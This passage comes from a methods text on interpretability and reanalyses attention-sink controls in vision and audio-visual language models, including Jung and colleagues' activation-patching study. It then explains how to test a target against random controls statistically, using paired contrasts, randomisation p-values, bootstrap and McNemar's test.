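Excluding text tokens from the pool prevents the worst cases. Two experiments that moved attention from sinks to the rest of the image support this. When Kang and colleagues moved attention away from all sinks, including text sinks, in every head of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model's scores on three benchmarks fell to zero. Zhang and colleagues moved attention only from visual sinks, also in every head, and accuracy in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B barely changed. The models differ, but the inclusion of text sinks is a likely reason for the different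 results.

Gemma-4 shows that visual sinks can be important too. Most of its layers can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, and a large image puts the text sink outside the question's window. In those layers, a few image tokens act as sinks instead. The table above shows that their contribution is at least as large as the whole output (other tokens partly cancel it). When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted inside the window, the text before the image took 37% to 49% of the question's attention, and attention to the strongest image token fell to between a fifth and a third of its previous level.

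A sink control in these layers of Gemma-4 would therefore measure how much the model depends on its substitute for the text sink. Before comparing sinks with a target, a researcher can ablate the sinks on questions unrelated to the hypothesis, such as text-only questions that follow an irrelevant picture. If accuracy collapses on those questions too, the sinks are structurally necessary, so they make a poor control.

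### Whether visual sinks contain information

An attention-sink control is easiest to interpret if the sinks are uninformative, but researchers disagree about whether they are. Kang and colleagues consider visual sinks uninformative, partly because they lie mostly in the background. In one photo collection, 90.5% of the sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all visual tokens, and in another the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. These differences are small, and background tokens can hold useful information, as Kumar S and colleagues found in CLIP. The masking result is stronger evidence that visual sinks are uninformative, as are Zhang and colleagues' measurements of what the sinks contribute.

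Luo and colleagues argue that this debate has mixed up two kinds of visual sink. Some arise in the vision encoder and enter the language model with large norms, while others look ordinary on entry and become sinks inside it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the sinks from the encoder have their largest values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, but Kang and colleagues' rule checks dimensions 1415 and 2533. A study that uses only their rule can therefore leave sinks from the encoder among its ordinary tokens.

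Luo and colleagues examined what encoder-born sinks contain by passing visual tokens through the language model, blocking attention between them, and converting the results into words. For 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the sinks produced many words related to the main subject, while other tokens produced far fewer. With only the encoder-born sinks as visual input, the model did well on questions about the general content of simple pictures. Removing the sinks improved performance on questions about local details in complex pictures.

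Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, studied encoder-born and language-model-born sinks in the same model. Among 576 visual tokens, they found an average of 2.6 encoder-born sinks and about 7 language-model-born sinks per layer. They trained simple classifiers to predict the number, size, colour and shape of objects from the hidden states. In the early and middle layers, the classifiers did better with either kind of sink than with five randomly chosen ordinary tokens, and the advantage was largest for the number of objects. Five scattered tokens are a weak baseline for counting because they may miss most of the objects, but the result is still evidence against the view that language-model-born sinks carry no information about the image.

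Fan and colleagues dispute that encoder-born sinks contain meaningful information about the picture. They found that these sinks look almost the same in every picture. When they deleted these sinks from LLaVA-1.5-7B's input, the average score across several groups of benchmarks went from 52.7 to 52.8. Deleting both kinds of sink also gave 52.8.

Highly similar vectors can still carry useful information. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 differ by 14% of that length, and encoder-born sinks have unusually long vectors. A classifier could use that difference to tell pictures apart. The deletion result is also compatible with Luo and colleagues' experiment, because deletion tests whether the sinks are necessary, while their experiment tests whether they are sufficient. A few sinks may contain enough information to answer a general question about a picture, and the other 570 or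 so tokens may contain it too.

Fan and colleagues report that LLaVA's language model gives little attention to encoder-born sinks, but Luo and colleagues measured 1.13% of the attention per encoder-born sink, compared with 1.27% per language-model-born sink and 0.15% per ordinary visual token. Choi and colleagues also found that both kinds of sink receive much more attention than ordinary tokens. Fan and colleagues used a length threshold of 75 and Luo and colleagues used 100, which may account for some of the disagreement.

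Information in a sink helps the model only if later computation uses it. Choi and colleagues tested this by scaling the keys of encoder-born sinks and of all other visual tokens by different amounts, one layer at a time. The best setting raised accuracy on fine-grained perception by up to 6.49 points. Every adjustment lowered accuracy on coarse perception, and even the best settings lowered it by up to 4.27 points. They conclude that the value of sinks depends on the task. However, the two scaling factors always summed to one, so no setting left both groups unchanged. The gains also come from the best of 11 settings. Scaling a random group of two or three tokens in the same way would show how much of the effect depends on sinks.

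On this evidence, a control should keep the two kinds of sink separate. Encoder-born sinks may well contain a summary of the scene, so when visual information is ablated, their effect can't be attributed to heavy attention alone. Subtracting that effect could make the contrast too small. Language-model-born sinks are closer to the intended control, but Choi and colleagues' classifier results suggest that they also contain some information.

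The dispute matters less when a researcher silences the sound and restores visual tokens, because the corrupted run already contains a sink's summary of the scene. The important question is whether the sink took up information about the sound inside the language model, which is why Jung and colleagues distinguish cross-modal sinks from unimodal ones.

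## A worked reading: where audio-visual models store shared information

In models that process video with sound, the tokens used as an attention-sink control may be the main carriers of the information under study. Jung and colleagues (ICML 2026) looked for soundtrack information in visual tokens and found more of it in sinks than in random tokens or tokens covering the object that made the sound. The paper's tables let readers check how much this result depends on the control, the corruption and the place of restoration.

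### Clips in which one modality decides the answer

The clips come from VGGSound, a collection of real-world videos with class labels. Jung and colleagues chose 20 classes that a model should recognize mainly by ear (sobbing, humming, a smoke detector beeping) and 20 that it should recognize mainly by sight (skiing, table tennis, swimming). Each class has 50 clips. The model picks the best description of a clip from 20 options, once with picture and sound, once with the sound alone and once with the picture alone. A clip is audio-dominant if

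answer(both) = answer(sound alone) ≠ answer(picture alone)

and video-dominant if the picture and the sound swap places in this formula. For Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, 349 of the 1,000 candidates in the first group were audio-dominant and 548 of the 1,000 in the second were video-dominant.

Without this filter, silencing the sound would often leave the answer unchanged, and there would be nothing to restore. But the filter also means that in every audio-dominant clip, the picture alone leads the model to a different answer. Sound may travel differently through the model when the two modalities agree, as when a dog visibly barks. The filter runs separately for each model, so the five models in the study were tested on different clips (between 141 and 369 audio-dominant ones), and the sizes of their raw effects are not comparable.

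For audio-dominant clips, Jung and colleagues set the raw audio to zero before it reached the encoder, then restored the clean hidden states of chosen visual tokens. Any information this recovered must have passed from the audio to those tokens. They restored the states at the input to attention in every layer so that the silenced audio could not corrupt them again in later layers. For video-dominant clips, they blanked the video and restored audio tokens.

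### How much crosses over

Restoring all 1,440 visual tokens raised the probability of the original answer by 9.61 percentage points. Jung and colleagues do not report how far the corruption had lowered that probability, but in an appendix test they restored all the audio tokens instead, and the probability rose by 63.72 points. This rise should equal the original fall, because restoring every audio token to its clean state in every layer removes all trace of the corruption and should therefore reproduce the clean run.

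On that reading, the visual tokens recover about 15% of what the silence removed. This suggests that most of the sound's influence normally bypasses the visual tokens, but 15% is not the exact share that passes through them, because the silenced audio tokens are still in place and may push the answer the other way. Any claim in this study about sinks as carriers applies only to the part that the visual tokens can recover.

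### Objects, sinks and random tokens

Jung and colleagues set two hypotheses against each other. Neo and colleagues had found that LLaVA keeps information about an object in the tokens that cover it, so sound might end up in the visual tokens of the object that makes it. Alternatively, sound might collect in sinks, which other studies had linked to information about the whole picture. A segmentation model found the object tokens. To find sinks, they counted the layers in which Kang and colleagues' rule flagged each token and took the most frequently flagged half of the whole input. (They repeated this with a third and a quarter.)

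These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni 7B on audio-dominant clips. The last column is a second measure from the paper, the fall in the probability of the wrong answer the model gave in the corrupted run.

| Restored visual tokens | Number | Gain for the original answer | Gain per 100 tokens | Fall of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,440 | 9.61 | 0.67 | 5.28 |
| Object | 613 | 5.04 | 0.82 | 2.44 |
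| Sinks | 603 | 6.24 | 1.03 | 2.94 |
| Random | 603 | 4.24 | 0.70 | 2.37 |
| Cross-modal sinks | 301 | 5.58 | 1.85 | 2.95 |
| Unimodal sinks | 301 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Sink tokens recovered 2.00 points more than random tokens and 1.20 more than object tokens. On the second measure the margins are only 0.57 and 0.50. Sinks also recovered more than both in the other four models. The evidence against the object hypothesis is at least as strong as the evidence for sinks, because in those four models object tokens recovered less than random ones. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, for example, 580 object tokens recovered 3.53 points and 605 random tokens recovered 4.05.

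The 603 sinks make up 42% of the visual tokens. Under the strict attention rule, Zhang and colleagues found at most about five sinks in a typical image, so most of these 603 tokens would be left out of an attention-sink control. The result does not depend on such a broad definition, because it also holds for smaller sets. With a quarter of the input, 256 sinks gave 3.26 points and 256 random tokens gave 1.93.

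### Sinks among the random tokens

The paper describes the random tokens as "sampled to match the number of sink tokens" but does not say whether the draw excluded the sinks. If sinks could be drawn, the contrast is between sinks and random sets that were themselves about 42% sinks.

The published numbers give a way to guess which rule applied. The following calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that the effects of separate groups of tokens add up. A draw of 603 tokens from all 1,440 should then recover its proportional share:

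603/1,440 × 9.61 = 4.02

The 837 tokens that are not sinks account for 9.61 − 6.24 = 3.37 points between them. A draw that excluded sinks should recover

603/837 × 3.37 = 2.43

The observed value, 4.24, is close to the first figure. The same calculation for all five models gives:

| Model | Expected from all visual tokens | Expected without sinks | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 4.02 | 2.43 | 4.24 |
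| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 3.29 | 0.61 | 4.05 |
| video-SALMONN-o1 7B | 15.98 | 8.34 | 20.43 |
| video-SALMONN2+ 7B | 3.01 | 1.45 | 4.21 |
| video-SALMONN2+ 3B | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.09 |

In every model, the observed value is closest to the first column but above it, so the effects are not additive. Splitting the sinks into two halves provides a check. In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the halves gave 0.65 and 5.58, which sum to 6.23, compared with 6.24 for all the sinks together. In video-SALMONN2+ 7B, they gave 2.32 and 4.16, which sum to 6.48, compared with 4.79 for all the sinks together. Tokens in that model apparently hold overlapping information, so a scattered sample can recover more than its proportional share whether or not it contains sinks.

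The calculation is therefore most trustworthy for the two Qwen models, where the halves add up to within 7%. In the 3B version, overlapping information would have to raise a sink-free draw from 0.61 to 4.05, which seems implausible. The draws probably included sinks, and if so, excluding them would widen the contrast from 2.00 to about 3.8 points in the 7B version and from 2.94 to about 6.4 in the 3B. Restoring all 837 non-sink tokens of the 7B version in a single run would test this directly, since the gain should be 3.37 if additivity holds.

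The overlap also limits what the random result can show about how information is spread. The 603 random tokens recovered 44% of the total effect, but because they were drawn from the whole pool, they include, on average, a proportional share of every kind of token. They would recover roughly that much even if all the information were in a few hundred tokens.

Another feature of the pool may have made the contrast too large. VGGSound clips last ten seconds, so 288 visual tokens, a fifth of the total, precede all the sound and cannot hold any of it. A draw from the other 1,152 would be expected to give 5.03 points. If the sinks all came after the first two seconds, the fair contrast would be 1.2 points rather than 2.0. On the same assumption, making both corrections would leave only 549 ordinary tokens. Together they would give 3.37 points, compared with 5.68 for an equal number of sinks, a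 contrast of 2.3. So the two problems could largely cancel, but the paper doesn't report where in the clip the sinks were.

### Cross-modal and unimodal sinks

Jung and colleagues next asked whether all sinks hold information about the other modality. They scored each sink by comparing the attention it receives from the two modalities:

MDS = (a_video − a_audio) / (a_video + a_audio)

Here a_video is the average attention that video tokens give to the sink, and a_audio is the average from audio tokens. The modality dominance score (MDS) is 1 if only video tokens attend to the sink and −1 if only audio tokens do. The paper divides the sinks into two equal groups. Among visual sinks, the half that receives a larger share of its attention from video is unimodal, and the other half is cross-modal.

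Cross-modal and unimodal sinks differ from each other much more than sinks differ from random tokens. In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the 301 cross-modal sinks make up only 21% of the visual tokens but gave 5.58 points, or 58% of the effect of all the visual tokens. The 301 unimodal sinks gave 0.65 points, while 256 random tokens gave 1.93. So the unimodal sinks seem to hold less information about the sound than ordinary visual tokens.

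For another target in the same model, the choice of sink control can reverse the conclusion. The object's tokens, for example, recover 0.82 points per hundred. The object would appear to be a special store of sound when compared with unimodal sinks, which recover 0.22, but would appear to hold less than any heavily attended token when compared with cross-modal sinks, which recover 1.85. If a paper reports an "attention-sink control" without saying which sinks it used, readers can't tell which comparison it made.

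The split between cross-modal and unimodal sinks matters less for audio tokens. When Jung and colleagues blanked the picture in video-dominant clips, 72 cross-modal audio sinks recovered 3.03 points and 72 unimodal ones recovered 1.93. With 30 tokens in each group, they recovered 1.45 and 1.27 points.

The word "cross-modal" is relative here. Among visual sinks in Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the median score was 0.45 and the middle half of the scores spanned 0.34, so at least three quarters of the scores were 0.11 or higher. Half of all the sinks count as cross-modal, so at least half of those must have received more attention from video than from audio.

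### Why the attention score predicts the effect

A visual token receives audio information by attending to audio tokens, but the score measures how much audio tokens attend to the visual token. An audio token can attend only to visual tokens that come before it in the sequence, so it cannot pass information back to them. Jung and colleagues motivate the score with earlier findings that visual sinks gather information from the tokens attending to them. That mechanism is impossible inside the language model, so the score must predict the effect for some other reason.

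One possible explanation is that the attention a restored token receives makes its state more influential. The later audio tokens hold only silence in the corrupted run. If they attend strongly to a restored visual token, they can carry its information about the sound to the question tokens. Two visual tokens could then hold the same information but have different indirect effects, because other tokens attend more to one of them.

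Position alone could also explain the link between the score and the effect. If the averages in the score include tokens that come too early to attend to the sink, the score depends on where the sink falls in the clip. Halfway through the last two-second chunk, 10% of the video tokens and 20% of the audio tokens are still to come. If these all attended to the sink equally, the score would be −0.33. Halfway through the first chunk, the shares are 90% and 100%, and the score would be −0.05. Late tokens would therefore tend to fall into the cross-modal group and early ones into the unimodal group. Late visual tokens also have more of the soundtrack to draw on, so position could influence the effect as well as the score.

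A useful control would split the ordinary visual tokens by the same score. If the half that attracts audio attention also recovered most of the effect, being a sink would explain little of it. Comparing each sink with ordinary tokens from the same part of the same chunk would then show how much of the difference comes from position.

Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, found that token order probably matters. They blocked attention between the two modalities in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B while it answered questions about people speaking in videos. On tasks that required matching sound to picture closely, stopping audio tokens from attending to video hurt performance more than stopping video tokens from attending to audio. They attribute this to each frame coming just before its own sound, which lets audio tokens attend to the matching frame but prevents the frame's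 tokens from attending to that sound. The restoration results fit this explanation. In the 7B version, 249 audio tokens recovered 8.21 points of visual information, about five times as much per token as the visual tokens recovered of the sound, although the two figures come from different clips.

### Sinks that appear only in late layers

Suharitdamrong and colleagues also studied sinks, and their conclusion seems to contradict the idea that sinks carry information. In the 3B model, a few visual tokens, generally the first of a frame, suddenly attracted heavy attention at layer 31 of 36. These tokens had large values in the same two dimensions that Jung and colleagues used to detect sinks in this model. Suharitdamrong and colleagues then blocked all text tokens from attending to any video or audio token from that layer on. Accuracy went from 42.24% to 42.52%, and they concluded that the attention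 to these sinks is an artifact.

Both findings can be true. Jung and colleagues tested every layer, restoring all the visual tokens in ten neighbouring layers at a time, and the middle layers had the largest effect. Information about the sound could pass through visual tokens there and reach the question well before layer 31. In line with this, when Suharitdamrong and colleagues removed all video and audio tokens after layer 26 and most of the question's text after layer 29, accuracy on a second benchmark was 46.23%, compared with 45.75% for the intact model.

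Because sinks are sparse, many of the tokens labeled as sinks in the 3B model may not be sinks. Jung and colleagues classified about 605 of its visual tokens as sinks because their method always selects half of the input. If only a few tokens per frame ever pass the threshold, most of the 605 would have been flagged in almost no layers, and their rank would depend partly on how the code breaks ties. Reporting how many layers flagged each selected token would settle whether the label is accurate.

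### Steering attention toward cross-modal sinks

In a separate experiment, Jung and colleagues tested whether these sinks affect how models describe clips. During writing, they ran a second pass with more attention to cross-modal sinks and less to unimodal ones, then combined the predictions of both passes to produce the output. On about 360 animal clips, the share of Qwen2.5-Omni 7B's captions that mentioned something absent from the clip fell from 48.21% to 36.91%.

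Swapping the two groups should have made the captions worse, but the results were mixed. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell slightly, to 46.83%, while the share of all mentioned objects that were absent rose from 37.13% to 41.74%. Jung and colleagues suggest that extra attention to unimodal sinks adds few errors when the model is already either well grounded or prone to error. They did not test raising attention to one random group of tokens and lowering it to another, so part of the improvement could come from changing attention at all, regardless of which tokens are chosen.

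### Changing the corruption

To see whether the result depends on zeroing the sound, Jung and colleagues repeated the trace with two other corruptions. In one they added Gaussian noise to the raw input, and in the other they replaced the encoder's output with its mean. These are the gains for Qwen2.5-Omni 7B on audio-dominant clips:

| Restored visual tokens | Zeroed sound | Noise | Mean embedding |
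|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.61 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| Object | 5.04 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Sinks | 6.24 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Random | 4.24 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Cross-modal sinks | 5.58 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Unimodal sinks | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

They write that both alternatives agree with their findings. The noise results match almost exactly. With the mean embedding, however, object tokens overtake sinks, and the contrast between sinks and random tokens falls from 2.0 points to 0.3, or to 0.7 for the smaller set of about 360 tokens. Object tokens also do better on the second measure. Restoring them lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 points, while restoring the sinks raised it by 0.2.

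Sinks rank above objects under two of the three corruptions, and those two gave nearly the same numbers, perhaps because the encoder processes noise much like silence. The difference between cross-modal and unimodal sinks appears under all three. For video-dominant clips, sinks still rank first under the mean embedding, with 8.7 points compared with 7.8 for random tokens and 7.2 for object tokens.

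One possible reason for the change is that a silent soundtrack is itself informative. In the corrupted run, visual tokens may encode the silence, so restoring them both removes that information and brings back the sobbing or the alarm. If sinks encode silence especially strongly, zeroing the sound would inflate their effect. A mismatched donor, such as the same film with a different soundtrack, could separate these two effects, but the study has no such control.

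### Changing the place of restoration

Jung and colleagues also moved the restoration to two other places in each layer, after the attention block and after the feed-forward block, and again report that the findings hold.

The results after attention match the original ones to within 0.01 in nearly every row where the tokens are the same. They had to. When only the sound differs between two runs, it can enter a visual token only through attention. If the researcher restores what attention produces in every layer, the token's state is clean from the first layer to the last, exactly as if the researcher had restored it before attention. So the agreement is a check on the code and adds no independent evidence. (One figure for the 3B version does differ, with 7.26 points for sinks where the main table has 6.99, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

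The repetition is useful in another way, because the random rows seem to come from fresh draws. In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, 603 random tokens gave 4.24 points the first time and 4.01 the second. In the 3B version, 354 random tokens gave 2.71 and about the same number gave 2.21. In video-SALMONN-o1 7B, where all the effects are larger, 818 random tokens gave 20.43 and then 19.19, a shift of 1.24 points. These shifts are small compared with the contrasts between sinks and random tokens in the same models. In video-SALMONN2+ 3B, however, the average for 506 random tokens moved by 0.15 points, more than half of the contrast of 0.24. (The paper gives no confidence intervals.)

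Restoring after the feed-forward block appears, from the numbers, to replace only what that block adds to a token and to leave attention's direct contribution corrupted, so its effects should be smaller than those of restoring before attention. The table gives points before attention, then points after the feed-forward block.

| Model | All visual tokens | Sinks minus random | Cross-modal minus unimodal sinks |
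|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 9.61 → 4.68 | 2.00 → 0.70 | 4.93 → 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 7.83 → 3.77 | 2.94 → 0.90 | 5.68 → 2.26 |
| video-SALMONN-o1 7B | 35.55 → 5.80 | 4.90 → 1.47 | 14.05 → 0.21 |
| video-SALMONN2+ 7B | 6.45 → 2.97 | 0.58 → 0.05 | 1.84 → 0.14 |
| video-SALMONN2+ 3B | 1.92 → 0.84 | 0.24 → 0.04 | 1.06 → 0.33 |

The cross-modal sinks keep a clear lead in both Qwen models. They lose almost all of it in video-SALMONN-o1, and both contrasts nearly vanish in video-SALMONN2+ 7B. These figures don't refute the main result, because restoring before attention is the better test of what a token as a whole contains. But Jung and colleagues describe the figures as "consistent with the main results", which is true only for the Qwen models.

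The same appendix table gives 5.05 points for the object tokens of Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, more than the 4.68 for all the visual tokens. The 5.05 and the figure beside it are identical to the entries in the table for restoration after attention, which suggests a copying error. Taken at face value, the 5.05 would mean that object tokens score far higher than sinks.

### A model with nothing to localize

For video-dominant clips in video-SALMONN2+ 3B, restoring all 60 audio tokens changed the probability of the original answer by −0.05 points. Restoring only the sinks changed it by −0.02, only the random tokens by −0.02, and only the object tokens by −0.01. Because restoring all the tokens recovered nothing, the ranking of these subsets can't show where the information is stored.

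In the 7B version, restoring all the audio tokens gave 0.46 points. The largest set of sinks gave 0.28 points, compared with 0.21 for random tokens, but the two smaller sets gave less than random tokens did (0.08 compared with 0.12, and 0.06 compared with 0.21). Jung and colleagues attribute the weaker effect in these models to the small number of restored tokens and see the same overall trend. The number of tokens can't be the whole explanation for the 3B version, where restoring every audio token had no effect either. These two models neither support nor contradict the claim about sinks in the video-dominant setting. Such an analysis should start with the effect of restoring all tokens and compare subsets only if that effect reaches a minimum size.

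### Ranking tokens one at a time

All these comparisons use groups that the researchers chose in advance. As a check, Jung and colleagues restored single tokens in 100 clips, ranked them by their effect and counted how many of the strongest were sinks or object tokens. In audio-dominant clips, sinks and object tokens made up 71% of the top 5%. They take this as support for their choice of groups.

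The 71% share of sinks and object tokens among the strongest tokens means little without their share among all visual tokens. The average clip in the main experiment had 603 sinks and 613 object tokens. If the two groups overlapped only by chance, they would cover about 67% of the visual tokens, and with no overlap they would cover 84%. The 71% is therefore close to what a random selection would give, or below it. The share also rose to 77% when the top 20% of tokens were included. If the strongest tokens were especially likely to be sinks or object tokens, the share should have fallen as weaker tokens were added.

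The same problem affects Jung and colleagues' estimate of how much information lies outside the sinks and object tokens. Restoring those two groups together gave 83% of the effect of restoring all the visual tokens, and restoring the remaining tokens gave 20%. They call the remaining tokens' contribution minimal, but those tokens may be only 16% to 33% of the total, which would make their contribution roughly proportional to their number or somewhat less.

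Jung and colleagues do not claim that cross-modal information is stored only in the hubs they identified, which they call "disproportionately dominant". That fits the results for cross-modal sinks in the Qwen models, where a fifth of the visual tokens recovered more than half of the effect with zeroed sound and nearly half with the mean embedding. In their summary for general readers, they go further, saying that shared information is concentrated in sinks rather than "stored mainly in object-specific regions". For Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, however, object-specific regions rank above sinks when the mean embedding replaces the sound.

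## Testing whether the target differs from the control

The audio-visual study reported how far sinks beat random tokens, but not how much that margin would change with other random tokens or other clips. To find out, a researcher first computes the contrast separately for each example:

d_i = T_i − (C_i1 + C_i2 + … + C_iB) / B

T_i is the target's effect on example i, C_ib is the effect of the b-th random set on the same example, and B is the number of random draws. The study-wide contrast is the mean of d_i over all n examples. It needs its own test because the usual alternative, testing the target and the control separately against zero, can mislead.

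### Why two separate tests are not enough

A significant effect for the target and a non-significant one for the control don't show that the two effects differ. Suppose that ablating the target lowers the probability of the right answer by 0.28 and ablating random tokens lowers it by 0.13, each with a standard error of 0.10. The target's effect is highly significant (p = 0.005) and the control's is not (p = 0.2). But the difference between them is 0.15, and if the two effects come from separate sets of examples, its standard error is 0.14. A difference that size would often arise by chance (p = 0.29).

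*The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) makes this point about statistics in general. The z-scores here, 2.8 and 1.3, come from *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses* (Gelman, 2016), which uses them to illustrate it.

Using the same examples for both interventions usually helps. If s_T and s_C are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the effects across examples, the standard error of the contrast is

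√( s_T² + s_C² − 2 · r · s_T · s_C )

If the target and control effects have a correlation of r = 0.8 instead of 0, the standard error of their difference falls from 0.14 to 0.063, and the same difference of 0.15 becomes significant (p = 0.02). Testing each effect separately against zero gives the same two p-values at either correlation, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared target and control directly. They removed attention heads in Gemma-4-12B by switching them off, then measured how closely its answers to everyday causal questions still matched people's. Removing heads that respond to a question's incidental content reduced the match more than removing random heads did (regression coefficient −0.21, standard error 0.015). Removing heads that respond to the abstract relation reduced the match less than removing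 random heads did, which a comparison with only the intact model could not have shown. The standard error may be too small because each larger set of removed heads contained the smaller ones. The same difference across 15 models, −0.124, is stronger evidence.

### How many random draws a small p-value needs

A randomisation test asks how often a random set does as well as the target. The researcher computes the control's average effect over all examples for each of B draws and counts the draws whose average is at least as large as the target's:

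p = (1 + number of draws at least as large as the target) / (B + 1)

If the target were no different from a random set, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values. Its chance of ranking first would be 1/(B + 1), which is the smallest possible p-value.

| Random draws | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 0.001 |

Three seeds, the number in both localization studies from 2026, can't give a significant result on this test however large the contrast is. (They can still give a reliable average, and a test across examples remains available.)

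Leaving out the added 1s is a common mistake. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using the simple proportion of draws as the p-value leads to rejecting a true null hypothesis too often. At a nominal level of 5%, the actual false positive rate with 20 draws is 2/21, or 9.5%. With three draws it is 25%, because the target exceeds all three by chance one time in four, which gives p = 0.

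When 30 layers are each tested at a threshold of 0.05, one or two will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0017 here, and no layer can reach that with fewer than 599 draws. An alternative that needs fewer draws is to record the largest effect across all layers for the target and for each draw, then rank those maxima in a single test.

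The number of distinct control sets limits how small a p-value can be for a single image. For example, an image with four attention sinks has only six pairs of sinks, so a two-sink control can't give a p-value below 1/7, or about 0.14. Drawing the same pairs repeatedly adds no information. In a test across many images, the number of combinations grows quickly and this limit stops mattering.

The p-value also depends on the pool of controls. A target that beats 999 scattered sets has a p-value of 0.001 against scattered sets, but it might not beat solid blocks of the same size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the same formula, but each control is a copy of the network with random weights. Simple classifiers could predict the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of the language model BERT with accuracy far above guessing, but no layer did significantly better than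 100 random copies.

### Variation between draws and between examples

The contrast would change if the researcher drew other random tokens, and it would also change with other clips. Suppose the true contrast varies between clips with a standard deviation σ_E, and the control's effect on a given clip varies between draws with a standard deviation σ_D. With B fresh draws for every clip, the standard error of the mean contrast is

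√( σ_E²/n + σ_D²/(nB) )

If all clips share the same draws, as when a study picks one set of random heads or grid positions for the whole dataset, an unlucky draw affects every clip. In the extreme case where it affects them all equally, the second term becomes σ_D²/B and no longer shrinks as the number of clips grows. The table gives the standard errors for σ_E = 0.20 and σ_D = 0.10.

| Clips | Draws | Fresh draws for each clip | Same draws for all clips |
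|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.102 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.020 | 0.037 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.100 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.033 |

With fresh draws, going from one draw to ten barely reduces the error. Keeping one draw and using four times as many clips halves the error, with fewer than half as many control runs as ten draws would need. With shared draws, adding draws reduces the error substantially, while adding clips barely helps.

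Many papers report the standard deviation between seeds, which covers only part of the uncertainty. In the first row, the control's average would vary by about 0.01 between seeds if each seed used fresh draws, which is less than half of the contrast's standard error. A randomisation test also keeps the clips fixed, so a small p-value shows that the target beats random sets on these clips but doesn't show that it would on new ones.

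### A paired bootstrap on eight clips

The bootstrap estimates variation between examples by resampling the available examples. In this invented data set, each effect is a drop in the probability of the right answer, and each control value is an average over several draws.

| Clip | Target | Control | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
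| 4 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 0.275 | 0.195 | 0.08 |

The researcher draws eight clips from these eight at random, allowing repeats, and averages their contrasts. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages runs from 0.03 to 0.13. The interval excludes zero, so the target's advantage is unlikely to be due to which clips happened to be included.

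The bootstrap is paired because each clip's target and control effects are resampled together. Resampling the two columns separately would widen the interval to about −0.06 to 0.22. The extra width comes from differences between clips that affect target and control alike, such as clip 1 being easy to disrupt and clip 8 being hard.

With so few clips, the bootstrap interval is somewhat too narrow; a t-interval for the same data runs from 0.02 to 0.14. If several questions come from the same film, the researcher should resample films rather than questions, because answers about one film tend to be correlated.

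### Random layers that were not alike

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports a control whose average was decided by one draw. The study used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a text model with 6 layers of ordinary attention and 18 layers of linear attention, a variant that needs less compute. Removing the six ordinary layers raised perplexity (the exponential of the model's average loss per token; lower is better) from 7.6 to 625. Removing six random layers as a control gave a mean perplexity of 41,154 over five draws, with a standard deviation of 81,609.

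On those averages, removing random layers is 66 times as harmful as removing the attention layers. But one of the five random draws included the model's first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370. Without that draw, the random average is 350, and removing the attention layers is almost twice as harmful as removing random ones. Borobia and colleagues report both figures and advise caution about the comparison.

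A random set of six of the 24 layers includes the first layer a quarter of the time. Five draws would all miss it with probability 0.75⁵, or 24%, so about one time in four the same experiment would have pointed to the opposite conclusion. The first layer uses linear attention and could never have been in the target, so a control for this target should exclude it or separately report the draws that include it.

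A randomisation test would have prevented either conclusion. At least one draw did as much damage as the target. The other four averaged 350, so at most two of those four could have done as much. The p-value is therefore between 0.33 and 0.67.

The scale also affects the size of the gap. On average loss, the logarithm of perplexity, the target scores 6.44 and the five draws average at most 7.13. That average corresponds to a perplexity of at most about 1,250, which is twice the target's, compared with 66 times when perplexity is averaged directly. Using the logarithm keeps one extreme draw from dominating the average, but five draws are still too few.

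The significance tests bootstrap the drop in benchmark scores from the intact model. They show that removing these layers lowers scores, but not whether it lowers them more or less than removing random layers does.

### An exact paired test on 25 prompts

When each outcome is either right or wrong, the paired test is McNemar's. It ignores the examples on which target and control agree and tests whether the rest favour one side. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, applied it to Minerva-7B, an Italian and English text model. Each of their 25 prompts contained a falsehood that the model went along with, even though the right word was detectable in its hidden states. One example they give is a question about the population of "London, capital of France".

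They computed the direction in the hidden states that corresponds to the false word and removed it, at every position in a band of later layers:

h ← h − ⟨h, v⟩ v

Here v is a vector of length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the hidden state h extends along it. The procedure was repeated with three control directions.

| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| False word | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
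| Random | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
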